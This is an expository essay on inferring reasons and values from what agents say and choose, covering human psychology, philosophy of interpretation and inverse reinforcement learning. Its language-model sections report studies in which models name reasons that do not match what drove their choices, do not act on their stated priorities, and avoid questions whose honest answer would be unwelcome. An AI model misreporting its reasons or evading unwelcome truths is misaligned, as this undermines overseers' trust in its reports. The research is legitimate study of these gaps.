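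Grassi and colleagues think that people often notice the switch and keep quiet about it. They point out that earlier experimenters counted a switch as unnoticed if the participant said nothing, although nobody had asked participants to report mistakes. In two experiments with 64 people in total, they switched photographs on a computer screen and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after switches whether or not the person mentioned them, and participants later identified switches they hadn't mentioned at the time. This is good evidence that people aren't completely blind to the switches, but widened pupils don't prove that someone knows what has happened, and only 11 people in the first experiment provided pupil data for switches they did not report.

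If Grassi and colleagues are right, some participants gave their explanations out of politeness or puzzlement rather than by mistake. Either way, the participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. An observer who encourages people to speak up may learn of more mistakes, but only those that people had noticed.

A choice can also change what the chooser likes. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes evidence, which some researchers dispute, that people come to like an option more after choosing it and like the rejected one less. Someone who sincerely explains a choice afterwards may then be describing a preference that the choice helped to create.

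### When people can report their thoughts

Ericsson and Simon accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's results but not the general distrust of verbal reports that other psychologists drew from them. Their main claim is that people report accurately when they can still remember what they were attending to. When people are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

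They argue that in many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked participants for inferences. Asking people why they accepted more electric shocks than average invites them to make up a theory. A participant who saw one version of an experiment can't remember why they behaved differently from people who saw another version, because they never thought about that comparison. In most of the studies, participants also answered after enough time had passed for their thoughts to fade from memory.

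Both sides discuss an experiment that Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. A difficult solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Nisbett and Wilson emphasise that fewer than a third mentioned his hint, and that those who had earlier seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon reply that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step remembered the hint. Those who did not mention it said the solution came all at once, which suggests that a thought can lead to an action too quickly for the person to remember the thought.

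On this view, the best reports come from people who say what they are thinking while they act or immediately afterwards. In a card-sorting study by Schwartz, the reasons people gave were consistent with where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), people who spoke while deciding revealed more about the steps of the decision than people who spoke afterwards. However, thinking aloud tends to slow people down and can change how well they perform some tasks.

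Even a good record may be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that such a record is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. If the parent mutters "the clinic's shut" before breaking the pharmacy window, the observer learns that the parent was thinking about the clinic, which supports the last-resort rule. The observer learns little if the parent doesn't mention a clinic.

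This defence of verbal reports does not cover the questions that would help the observer most. The answer to "Would you have stolen it if the clinic had been open?" would distinguish the last-resort rule from the other three. But as Ericsson and Simon say, people can't answer a hypothetical question by remembering how they thought, because they were never in that situation. Unless the parent had considered the possibility before stealing, the answer is a prediction, not a report of the thinking behind the theft. The prediction may be a good one, since people know a lot about themselves.

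### Words that do not guide the choice

Someone can sincerely state a rule and act exactly as it requires without being guided by it. An official might say "safety first" before approving each design and always approve the cheapest. If the cheapest design has also been the safest every time, the official's choices match the stated rule. To find out whether safety or price guided those choices, an observer needs cases in which the safest design is not the cheapest.

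Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared language models' words and choices in this way. They wrote problems in which a model chose between two options, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. In one set the options were drugs, rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other sets concerned public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so no choice was obvious. The model also named the single attribute that had mattered most to its choice.

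Freedman and Toni tested four families of models, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting, making eight settings in all. For each setting and subject, they collected 4,800 answers to 400 problems, varying the order of the options and attributes and asking each version three times. They then fitted a statistical model called a logistic regression to the choices. If *p* is the probability of choosing option A, the formula is

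log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄.

Each *d* is the difference between the options on one attribute, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. Each *β* is a weight the researchers estimate from the choices. The weight times the difference is that attribute's contribution, which favours A if positive and B if negative. The revealed driver is the attribute whose contribution most favours the option the formula predicts. The following example uses invented weights and sets *β*₀ to zero.

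| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | medium | high | −1 | −1.5 |
| Safety | 1.2 | high | low | 2 | 2.4 |
| Durability | 0.8 | medium | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | low | medium | −1 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 0.4, which makes the probability of choosing drug A about 60 per cent, so the formula predicts A. The revealed driver is safety. Efficacy has a larger weight, but here it favours the other drug.

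Freedman and Toni tested the formula on 100 further problems for each subject. It predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices overall, but the attribute that the language model named matched the revealed driver only 61.0 per cent of the time.

| Subject | Choices that the formula predicted | Named attribute matched the revealed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policies | 83.2% | 69.7% |
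| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The models named the revealed driver far more often than the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models named it in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. In every subject, the thinking setting gave a better match than the non-thinking one for three of the four model families and a worse match for the fourth, Ministral. Freedman and Toni also had the same models score how decisive each attribute was in a separate conversation. This did not improve the match overall, as the top-scoring attribute was the revealed driver 61.3 per cent of the time.

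The revealed driver is itself an inference, so the 39 per cent figure does not show that the models misreported their reasons that often. Freedman and Toni call their formula a reconstruction, not direct access to the truth. It assumes that the contributions add up, and that moving from low to medium matters as much as moving from medium to high. A model might instead reject any drug with low safety and then take the more effective one. That rule could produce many of the same choices for different reasons. Freedman and Toni got similar overall results from two other statistical models, which is reassuring, but those models also used only the choices.

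The headline figure also depends on the definition of the driver, which is the attribute that best supports the *predicted* choice. The prediction was wrong about a fifth of the time, and in those cases a language model that named an attribute favouring its actual choice could not match the driver. If the models always named such an attribute, all the matches came from the 80.4 per cent of cases that the formula predicted correctly, and the match rate within those cases was about 76 per cent.

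Near ties account for some of the remaining disagreement, since naming the second of two attributes that matter almost equally is hardly an error. In a separate analysis, Freedman and Toni worked out the driver from each model's actual choice and compared cases in which one attribute was clearly ahead with cases in which two were close. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0 per cent of the closest quarter of cases, but in only 11.0 per cent of the clearest quarter.

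Changing the problems gave the best evidence that the formula sometimes identified the reason for a choice better than the model's own words did. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named attribute and the revealed driver differed. Removing the revealed driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of them, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent. Some of these changes may have been chance, because the models did not always give the same answer to the same problem, but chance alone would not explain the gap between the two rates.

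### Stated and revealed preferences in language models

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices. Several research groups have looked for a gap between the two in language models. Their results depend heavily on what they count as a statement and what they count as a choice.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions and paired each with more specific scenarios. They asked a model ten versions of each general question to estimate how often it favoured a principle, then measured how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle. The two proportions differed by an average of 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because 84 per cent of its answers to the general questions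 were neutral.

A test of GPT-4.1 resembles the stockings experiment. Playing Peter, an attractive man who earns $80,000 a year, the model chose a very attractive woman over a better-paid woman of average appearance. Playing Kate, who has the same looks and income, it chose the better-paid man. When asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and financial stability but not the chooser's gender, which the researchers had changed.

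Other examples are less convincing. GPT-4.1 answered that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then that a self-driving car should swerve into one person to save five but should not swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation from the stated principle, but a principle about sacrificing one person does not cover sacrificing two. The model's rule may include a limit that did not come up in the general question. In the dating example, the general question was about what people prioritise when they choose a partner, which is different from what Peter or Kate should prefer.

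Mahajan and colleagues found that the match between a model's stated and revealed values depends on which answers it is allowed to give. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For the stated ranking, each model compared the values two at a time. For the revealed ranking, it chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. When the models had to pick one side every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely, and for one large Llama model it was about 0.2. That model's correlation rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the abstract comparisons. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below.

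Their explanation is that forcing a choice produces an answer even where a model has no firm preference. Letting the model decline the abstract comparisons removes the weak preferences and leaves the strong ones, which predict its choices better. In the dilemmas, though, many models declined so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. "Depends" may be the most accurate answer from an agent whose priorities change with circumstances. If an observer forces such an agent to rank its priorities, the ranking won't describe a rule that the agent follows.

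Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. If the stated ranking guided the model's choices, this should have brought it closer to the ranking inferred from those choices. The two rankings moved closer together for a few models but further apart for many, including every Claude model tested. So an agent may not act on its stated priorities even when they are in its instructions.

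In both studies, the "revealed" preferences came from imaginary situations, such as a model saying it would swerve a car it was not driving. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Gu and colleagues in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In their own experiments, 20 models had to do whichever task they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when the tasks required the same amount of text.

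In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They almost always preferred questions that led to the kind of writing they produced when free to write about anything. They avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that this lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14 per cent of the time.

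Making the models do the tasks is an improvement, because a choice with no consequences is close to being another statement. But Wang and colleagues did not also ask the models what they preferred in general, so they did not measure a gap between words and choices. They also acknowledge that the models may have responded to something that merely correlates with the questions' labels. For example, a model that seems to avoid unwelcome truths might be avoiding questions about the asker's personal life. They controlled for 15 features of the questions, but a feature they did not think of could still explain the choices.

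### What words can add

Despite these problems, an observer should listen to what the parent says. Suppose the parent says, "I'd never take medicine that another sick child was waiting for." None of the four rules contains this exception, and the observer might have watched the parent for years without thinking of it. The statement may be insincere, but it gives the observer a new candidate rule to test.

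The parent can also say what they would do in cases that the observer will never see, or that it would be wrong to stage, like the one with the free clinic. Their answer is only a prediction, but so is the observer's guess, and the parent may know things about their own habits and fears that the observer does not.

Trust in such a prediction should depend partly on how the parent's other predictions turn out. The observer can write down what the parent says about several ordinary situations, wait for some of them to happen, and count how often the parent was right. The observer should record the statements beforehand, because an explanation given afterwards can fit whatever the parent did. The test is also better if the statement does not influence the choice. Gu and colleagues recommend a new chat for each question because a language model tends to stay consistent with what it has already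 said in a conversation. People can't start afresh, and a parent who has announced a rule may follow it to avoid looking like a hypocrite.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders also helps here. If the parent says they would use a free clinic for cough syrup and then does, the observer has little new reason to trust the parent's words, because almost anyone could have predicted it. If the parent says they would risk arrest to steal medicine for a stranger and later does, the observer has a better reason to believe what the parent says about cases that have not come up, because few outsiders would have predicted it.

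## Separating what an agent values from what it believes

Finding the rule that governs someone's choices doesn't show what they value. Suppose an observer learns that Ben buys the same tin of anchovies every Friday, at any price up to £3. The observer can predict what Ben will buy, but Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the tin. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a simpler version of this example.

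One response is to give each explanation a probability. Suppose the observer starts with a 10 per cent chance that Ben wants anchovies and a 90 per cent chance that he wants tuna, and that shoppers who want anchovies take this tin 80 per cent of the time, while shoppers who want tuna take it by mistake 5 per cent of the time. When Ben takes it, the probability that he wants anchovies rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent. If the observer had started at 1 per cent because a friend had said that Ben hates anchovies, the result would be about 14 per cent. The observer's conclusion depends on what they assumed about Ben's tastes and about how often people misread tins.

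### Trading beliefs against wants

If people choose by expected value, a difference in beliefs can exactly offset a difference in wants. To find the expected value of an option, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by how likely the person thinks it is, and add up the results. If Ben is 90 per cent sure the tin contains anchovies, and values anchovies at 10 and tuna at 0, the tin is worth 9 to him. It is also worth 9 if he is 90 per cent sure it contains tuna and values tuna at 10 and anchovies at 0, so he would pay the same price for it in both cases.

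A clearer label would settle Ben's case, because he would then put the tin back if he wanted tuna. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) sets out an argument by David Lewis about possibilities that no evidence would help the agent tell apart. For example, a donor might give to a distant charity and never hear what became of the money. The numbers below come from Elliott's abstract example, rescaled so that the chances add to 1.

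| Where the money goes | Chance, interpretation A | Value, interpretation A | Chance, interpretation B | Value, interpretation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | 1/6 | 3 | 1/2 | 7 |
| Schools | 1/3 | 6 | 1/2 | 7 |
| Clinics | 1/2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The expected value of giving is 7 under both interpretations. Under A, the donor cares most about clinics and thinks the money will probably go to them. Under B, the donor cares least about clinics and is certain they will get nothing.

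Offering the donor another charity that builds only clinics would not by itself rule out interpretation B. The mathematics does not require the donor to value a clinic equally whichever charity paid for it, so an interpreter could adjust B to fit any answer. To reject B, the observer has to assume something about what people can reasonably care about.

### Lewis's radical interpretation

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked what makes it true that a person has certain beliefs and desires. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts alone, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis wanted to find the principles that connect the physical facts to the facts about Karl's mind. He was not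 proposing a practical method, since nobody could know so much.

He suggested six principles, four of which mainly concern Karl's language. The other two are more useful for interpreting Ben:

- **Charity:** represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire.
- **Rationalisation:** represent Karl as having beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out by saying that Karl's behaviour should have the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much he wants each outcome.

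Under Lewis's improved version of charity, the interpreter assumes that Karl learns from evidence in roughly the way we do and has roughly our basic values. The interpreter should therefore attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence, rather than assume that he agrees with us about everything. The match in values is only approximate because training can change what people value. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example.

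Both explanations of Ben's shopping satisfy Rationalisation, so the interpreter has to use Charity to choose between them. If similar tins on that shelf have always contained tuna, a reasonable person with Ben's history would expect tuna, and the interpreter has reason to think Ben made a mistake. If Ben has opened fifty of these tins and eaten the anchovies, a mistake is much less plausible.

Charity relies on the interpreter's own view of what is reasonable. Lewis admitted this and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair answer for one interpreter, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three charitable people with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same person differently.

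Lewis accepted that there may be no single right interpretation when every candidate violates some principle and several compromises are equally good. He thought the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be such a case. But he refused to believe that two conflicting interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If somebody proved they could, he said, it would show the list of principles was incomplete. Lewis called this belief a credo, and it gives an observer no reason to think the principles already listed are enough.

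Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, later corrected the theory, saying that an interpreter should consider Karl's kind and not only Karl. He compared Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In normal calculators of that model, a certain electronic state means that a particular number is in the memory. It means the same in the faulty one, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. Similarly, Karl may be in the state that makes most people seek fame, and so want fame without ever seeking it, which an observer could not discover by watching only him.

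### Whether choices fix beliefs and desires

Some philosophers have hoped to separate beliefs from desires using representation theorems from decision theory. These theorems concern people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. A typical axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the axioms hold, there are probabilities and utilities for which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, only one set of probabilities fits the preferences, and only one set of utilities does, apart from the choice of scale.

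The idea is easiest to see with bets. An observer could let Ben choose between winning £10 if the tin contains tuna and winning £10 if it contains anchovies. The prize is the same, so if Ben picks the tuna bet, he presumably thinks tuna is more likely. His taste in fish does not affect his choice, as long as £10 is worth the same to him whatever is in the tin.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem is enough for radical interpretation. Some leave beliefs undetermined, some apply to no real person, and some require information that the interpreter doesn't have. Lewis referred to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people have preferences between pieces of news. These preferences fix only the product of probability and utility. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, a woman called Karla considers two pieces of good news. One is that it will snow in London and she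 will have a successful career, and the other is the same but with snow in Copenhagen. The following numbers are invented, and news that was already certain has a utility of 0.

| News | Probability, version A | Utility, version A | Probability, version B | Utility, version B | Product in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London snow and career | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Copenhagen snow and career | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

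Karla prefers the London news in both versions. If we adjust the rest of her beliefs and desires to match, all her other preferences are also the same in both. But she thinks the Copenhagen news is more likely in version A and the London news is more likely in version B. Knowing all her preferences would therefore not reveal which news she thinks is more likely.

Savage avoided this problem by requiring people to have preferences about far more options, including "constant acts", which have the same outcome whatever happens. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that such acts are often impossible. If Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, she would need preferences about an act that has the same outcome whether or not everyone dies. Even a later version of Savage's theorem that needs only two constant acts has this difficulty.

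Other decision theorists have added information to Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce added facts about which things a person considers more likely, but a radical interpreter is supposed to work those out. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals, such as preferring to learn "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" rather than "if dinner is beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can watch someone choose between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice would reveal a preference between the two conditionals.

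Elliott agrees that choices do not determine beliefs and desires, but thinks the problem arises before anyone applies a theorem, because the theorems start from preferences and an observer usually sees only the option that a person likes best. Suppose Ben is choosing among a hundred tins in a supermarket, and we want to know how he ranks the 83rd against the 84th. We might ask what he would choose if only those two were left. But he would then have to believe that the other 98 were gone, and this could change his other beliefs too. He might suspect a food scare, for example, and his choice would then show what he prefers under that suspicion, which may differ from what he prefers on an ordinary Friday. Elliott allows that small restrictions may be harmless, so removing only the anchovies from the shelf could still tell us something.

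Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think Lewis's project fails if the argument from decision theory fails. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, replies that Lewis never relied on representation theorems. On this reading, Lewis considered the evidence a person has received as well as what they do, and how they would act if that evidence had been different. For example, someone who would run away from a clown may count as afraid of clowns even if they never meet one. Lewis also excluded unreasonable desires, such as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake. He expected people to be only roughly rational, so an interpreter can allow for mistakes such as misreading the label on a tin.

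Elliott is persuasive about what Lewis meant, but acknowledges that Lewis only sketched these principles. Until someone writes them out in full, nobody can check whether they would rule out all but one set of beliefs and desires for Ben.

### A reward function and a planner

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem because they want AI systems to learn what people value by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer already knows the person's policy, π, a full description of what the person does in each state. They then divide the policy into two parts. A reward function, *R*, gives a number to each action in each state. A planner, *p*, is anything that turns a reward function into a policy:

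*p*(*R*) = π

The planner includes everything between wanting and acting, such as reasoning skills, biases and false beliefs. Ben's misreading of the tin is therefore part of his planner.

Suppose Ben buys the tin every Friday, opens it at home and throws the anchovies away. At least five combinations of reward and planner produce exactly this behaviour. Most people would conclude that one of them is correct, namely that he wants tuna and keeps making the same mistake.

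| Interpretation of Ben | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tuna but makes mistakes | tuna is good | tries to get a high reward but misreads tins |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever Ben does in each state, 0 for anything else | picks the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever Ben does in each state, 0 for anything else | picks the action with the lowest reward |
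| No preferences | 0 for everything | ignores the reward and does what Ben does |
| Hates tuna and works against himself | tuna is bad | reverses the reward, then acts like the planner that misreads tins |

The fully rational Ben values buying anchovies and then values throwing them away. The anti-rational Ben dislikes everything he does and always picks the worst action available.

The last row shows how to construct an opposite for any interpretation. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the reward before using it, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we give this planner the reversed reward, the two minus signs cancel:

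(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Any reward function can fit Ben's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces his policy. Watching Ben for longer would not help, because the observer already knows what he would do in every state. Reward functions are ambiguous even if the observer assumes that the agent is rational, but that ambiguity does less harm, and suitable changes of environment can remove much of it.

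This matters if an AI system acts on the reward function it infers. Regret is the difference between what the system achieves for someone and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, if any reward function is possible, no policy is safe. Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

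### Why simplicity does not choose correctly

A simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability before any evidence comes in. Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's complexity, *K*, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show why the simplest explanation of Ben probably isn't the sensible one.

Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. If *c* is the length of a short instruction, then for every pair that fits,

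*K*(*p*, *R*) ≥ *K*(π) − *c*.

But the fully rational, fully anti-rational and no-preference interpretations take hardly more than the policy itself to write down. To describe a man with no preferences, for example, a program needs only Ben's policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. For each of these three pairs,

*K*(*p*, *R*) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*.

So all three are about as simple as any explanation of Ben can be.

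The sensible interpretation is probably more complex because it must specify which of Ben's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include the strength of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple formula that separates mistakes from preferences. These are good reasons to think the sensible interpretation is more complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is.

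If the conjecture is right, simplicity counts heavily against the sensible interpretation. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so an extra 20 bits make it about a million times less likely. Even if the conjecture is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a Ben who wants tuna from a Ben who hates it and works against himself, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program.

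The argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible interpretation was the shortest program, but they would have to know the right interpretation first. Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. If we also count running time, the no-preference interpretation still does well, because its planner only has to run Ben's policy. If we measure only the reward function, a reward of 0 for everything is as simple as possible. If we measure only the planner, the fully rational and anti-rational planners are extremely simple.

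### Assumptions that would help

The result is so strong partly because Armstrong and Mindermann count any function from rewards to policies as a planner. Most people would not say that someone who always does the worst thing by their own standards is planning. Armstrong and Mindermann allow this deliberately, to find out what an observer can learn from behaviour without further assumptions. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which nobody could learn from observation alone. Because people often agree about each other's mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share some of these assumptions.

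Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind. Rationalisation rules out the hypothesis that Ben acts against his own desires. Charity counts against the hypotheses that he wants nothing or that he values throwing away the food he has just bought.

Assuming too much can also cause errors. Many researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people usually choose well and their mistakes are random. But Ben makes the same mistake every Friday. After fifty Fridays, an observer who expected only random mistakes would be almost certain that he likes buying anchovies. Owain Evans and colleagues have modelled particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and inferred them together with a person's preferences. This is more realistic, but it could still go wrong if the person has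 a bias that the model leaves out.

Information about how an agent reaches its decisions could also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and must decide whether to call his bet or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls, perhaps to win the money or perhaps to flatter Bob by losing to him. These two aims give exactly opposite rewards in this hand.

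Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 per cent. Both programs call, but Alice wants to win if she is running the first and to lose if she is running the second. An observer who could read the program could tell which she wants, but would have to be sure that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that chance. Finding the corresponding quantity in a human brain would be much harder.

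### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx starts from a different problem. Even if an observer could infer some of a person's values from their behaviour, people also care about many things they never get a chance to act on. For instance, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though we have never seen him meet one. We assume he values his health and thinks a scorpion would threaten it.

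De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI system should make the same kind of inference. If something matters only as a means to something else, its value depends on how much difference the person thinks it makes. For an outcome *o* that may affect other outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the formula is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ).

Here *r*(*o*) is the value of *o* for its own sake. Each Impact is the expected value of *x* turning out one way or the other if *o* happens, minus the same expected value if *o* does not happen:

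Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*)*P*(*x* | *o*) + *V*(¬*x*)*P*(¬*x* | *o*)] − [*V*(*x*)*P*(*x* | ¬*o*) + *V*(¬*x*)*P*(¬*x* | ¬*o*)]

The symbol ¬ means "not", and *P*(*x* | *o*) is how likely the person thinks *x* is, given *o*. The probabilities should reflect only what *o* causes. If cautious people are more likely to get vaccinated, for example, the formula should not credit the vaccine with the benefits of their caution. The whole expression simplifies to

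Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) − *V*(¬*x*)] × [*P*(*x* | *o*) − *P*(*x* | ¬*o*)].

De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. To put invented numbers on it, suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her chance of getting flu is 4 per cent with the vaccine and 10 per cent without it. The impact on flu is then

(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = −4 + 10 = 6.

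Suppose she also thinks the vaccine has a 50 per cent chance of giving her a sore arm, which she values at −2, so this risk contributes −1. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine's total value to her is 0 + 6 − 1 = 5, and she gets it. If she believed she was already immune to flu, only the sore arm would count, so the total would be −1 and she would stay at home.

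An observer who knows these numbers can predict how much Miriam would value something new. If a nasal spray would reduce her chance of getting flu from 10 to 7 per cent, it should be worth 3 to her, ignoring side effects. An observer who knew only that she chooses vaccination might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and so expect her to carry on even if flu died out. De Font-Reaulx thinks many methods can lead to this mistake because they record how much people value things but not why.

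However, the proposal does not remove the original ambiguity. Impact is a difference in value multiplied by a difference in probability, so a change in the assumed beliefs can still offset a change in the assumed wants.

| Value of having flu | How Miriam thinks the vaccine changes her chance of flu | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | down 6 percentage points | 6 |
| −20 | down 30 percentage points | 6 |
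| +100 | up 6 percentage points | 6 |

In the last row, Miriam wants to catch flu, perhaps to get out of an exam, and believes the vaccine can cause it. She makes the same choice in all three rows, but her reaction to a guaranteed cure would be very different in each. An observer who assumes the wrong row will also get many of her other values wrong.

Seeing more of Miriam's choices can make some of these interpretations less plausible. If she also washes her hands and avoids people who are coughing, an observer who thinks she wants flu must suppose that she is wrong about those things too. A person with ordinary evidence is unlikely to have so many strange beliefs. But this argument assumes, as Lewis's Charity does, that she learns from evidence normally. It also assumes that she tries to get what she wants. An observer who supposes that her planner works against her can explain the same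 choices by reversing all her values at once, without changing any of her beliefs about flu.

The formula also needs some basic values to start from. De Font-Reaulx lists Liverpool scoring among the things people care about. If someone wants this for its own sake, that value is part of *r*(*o*), and an observer can't derive it from the person's other values. The proposal is therefore most useful to an observer who already knows many of the person's basic values and beliefs.

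Even a complete account would not settle what to do about values that rest on mistakes. De Font-Reaulx considers someone who wants to smoke only because they falsely believe that smoking is almost harmless. He leaves open whether an AI system should help them get cigarettes, which they want now, or act on what they would want if they knew the risks.

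## How learners choose between a narrow and a broad rule

Children learn many rules from a few examples, and adults seldom tell them exactly what each rule covers. A child who hears "Don't hit your sister" has to work out whether the rule also applies to friends, strangers and the dog. Like an observer watching a parent steal medicine, the child has evidence that fits both a narrow rule and a broad one.

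Some psychologists think that people use the size principle, a result in probability theory, to help them choose between narrow and broad rules. If the examples come at random from the cases a rule covers, each example that fits two rules is better evidence for the one that covers fewer cases.

### Deriving the size principle

A learner starts by giving each candidate rule *h* a prior probability, *P*(*h*). After the learner sees some examples, *X*, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

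*P*(*h* | *X*) = *P*(*X* | *h*)*P*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*X* | *h*′)*P*(*h*′)

The likelihood, *P*(*X* | *h*), is the probability of the examples *X* if *h* were the rule. The denominator sums over all the candidate rules and is the same for each, so we can compare two rules by their numerators alone.

If a rule covers size(*h*) cases and each example is a random draw from them, the probability of drawing any particular case is 1/size(*h*). For *n* independent draws, we multiply this by itself *n* times. For any rule that fits all the examples, then,

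*P*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *P*(*h*) × (1/size(*h*))ⁿ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A rule that fails to cover one of the examples gets a probability of zero.

Suppose a narrow rule covers 10 cases, and a broad rule covers those 10 and 30 others. A learner sees three examples, all among the 10. The likelihood of these examples is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000, under the narrow rule and (1/40)³, or 1 in 64,000, under the broad one. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. A learner who thought the two rules equally probable at the start should be 98.5 per cent confident in the narrow one.

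A learner should still choose the broad rule if its prior odds favoured that rule by more than 64 to 1.

| Prior odds, broad to narrow | Probability of the broad rule after three examples |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 13.5% |
| 64 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 to 1 | 61% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 94% |

*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) illustrates the idea with dice. Somebody rolls a die eight times and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. The die might have four sides or ten, but eight rolls of four or lower would be a suspicious coincidence with ten sides. Under the formula, these rolls are (10/4)⁸, or about 1,500, times as likely with a four-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

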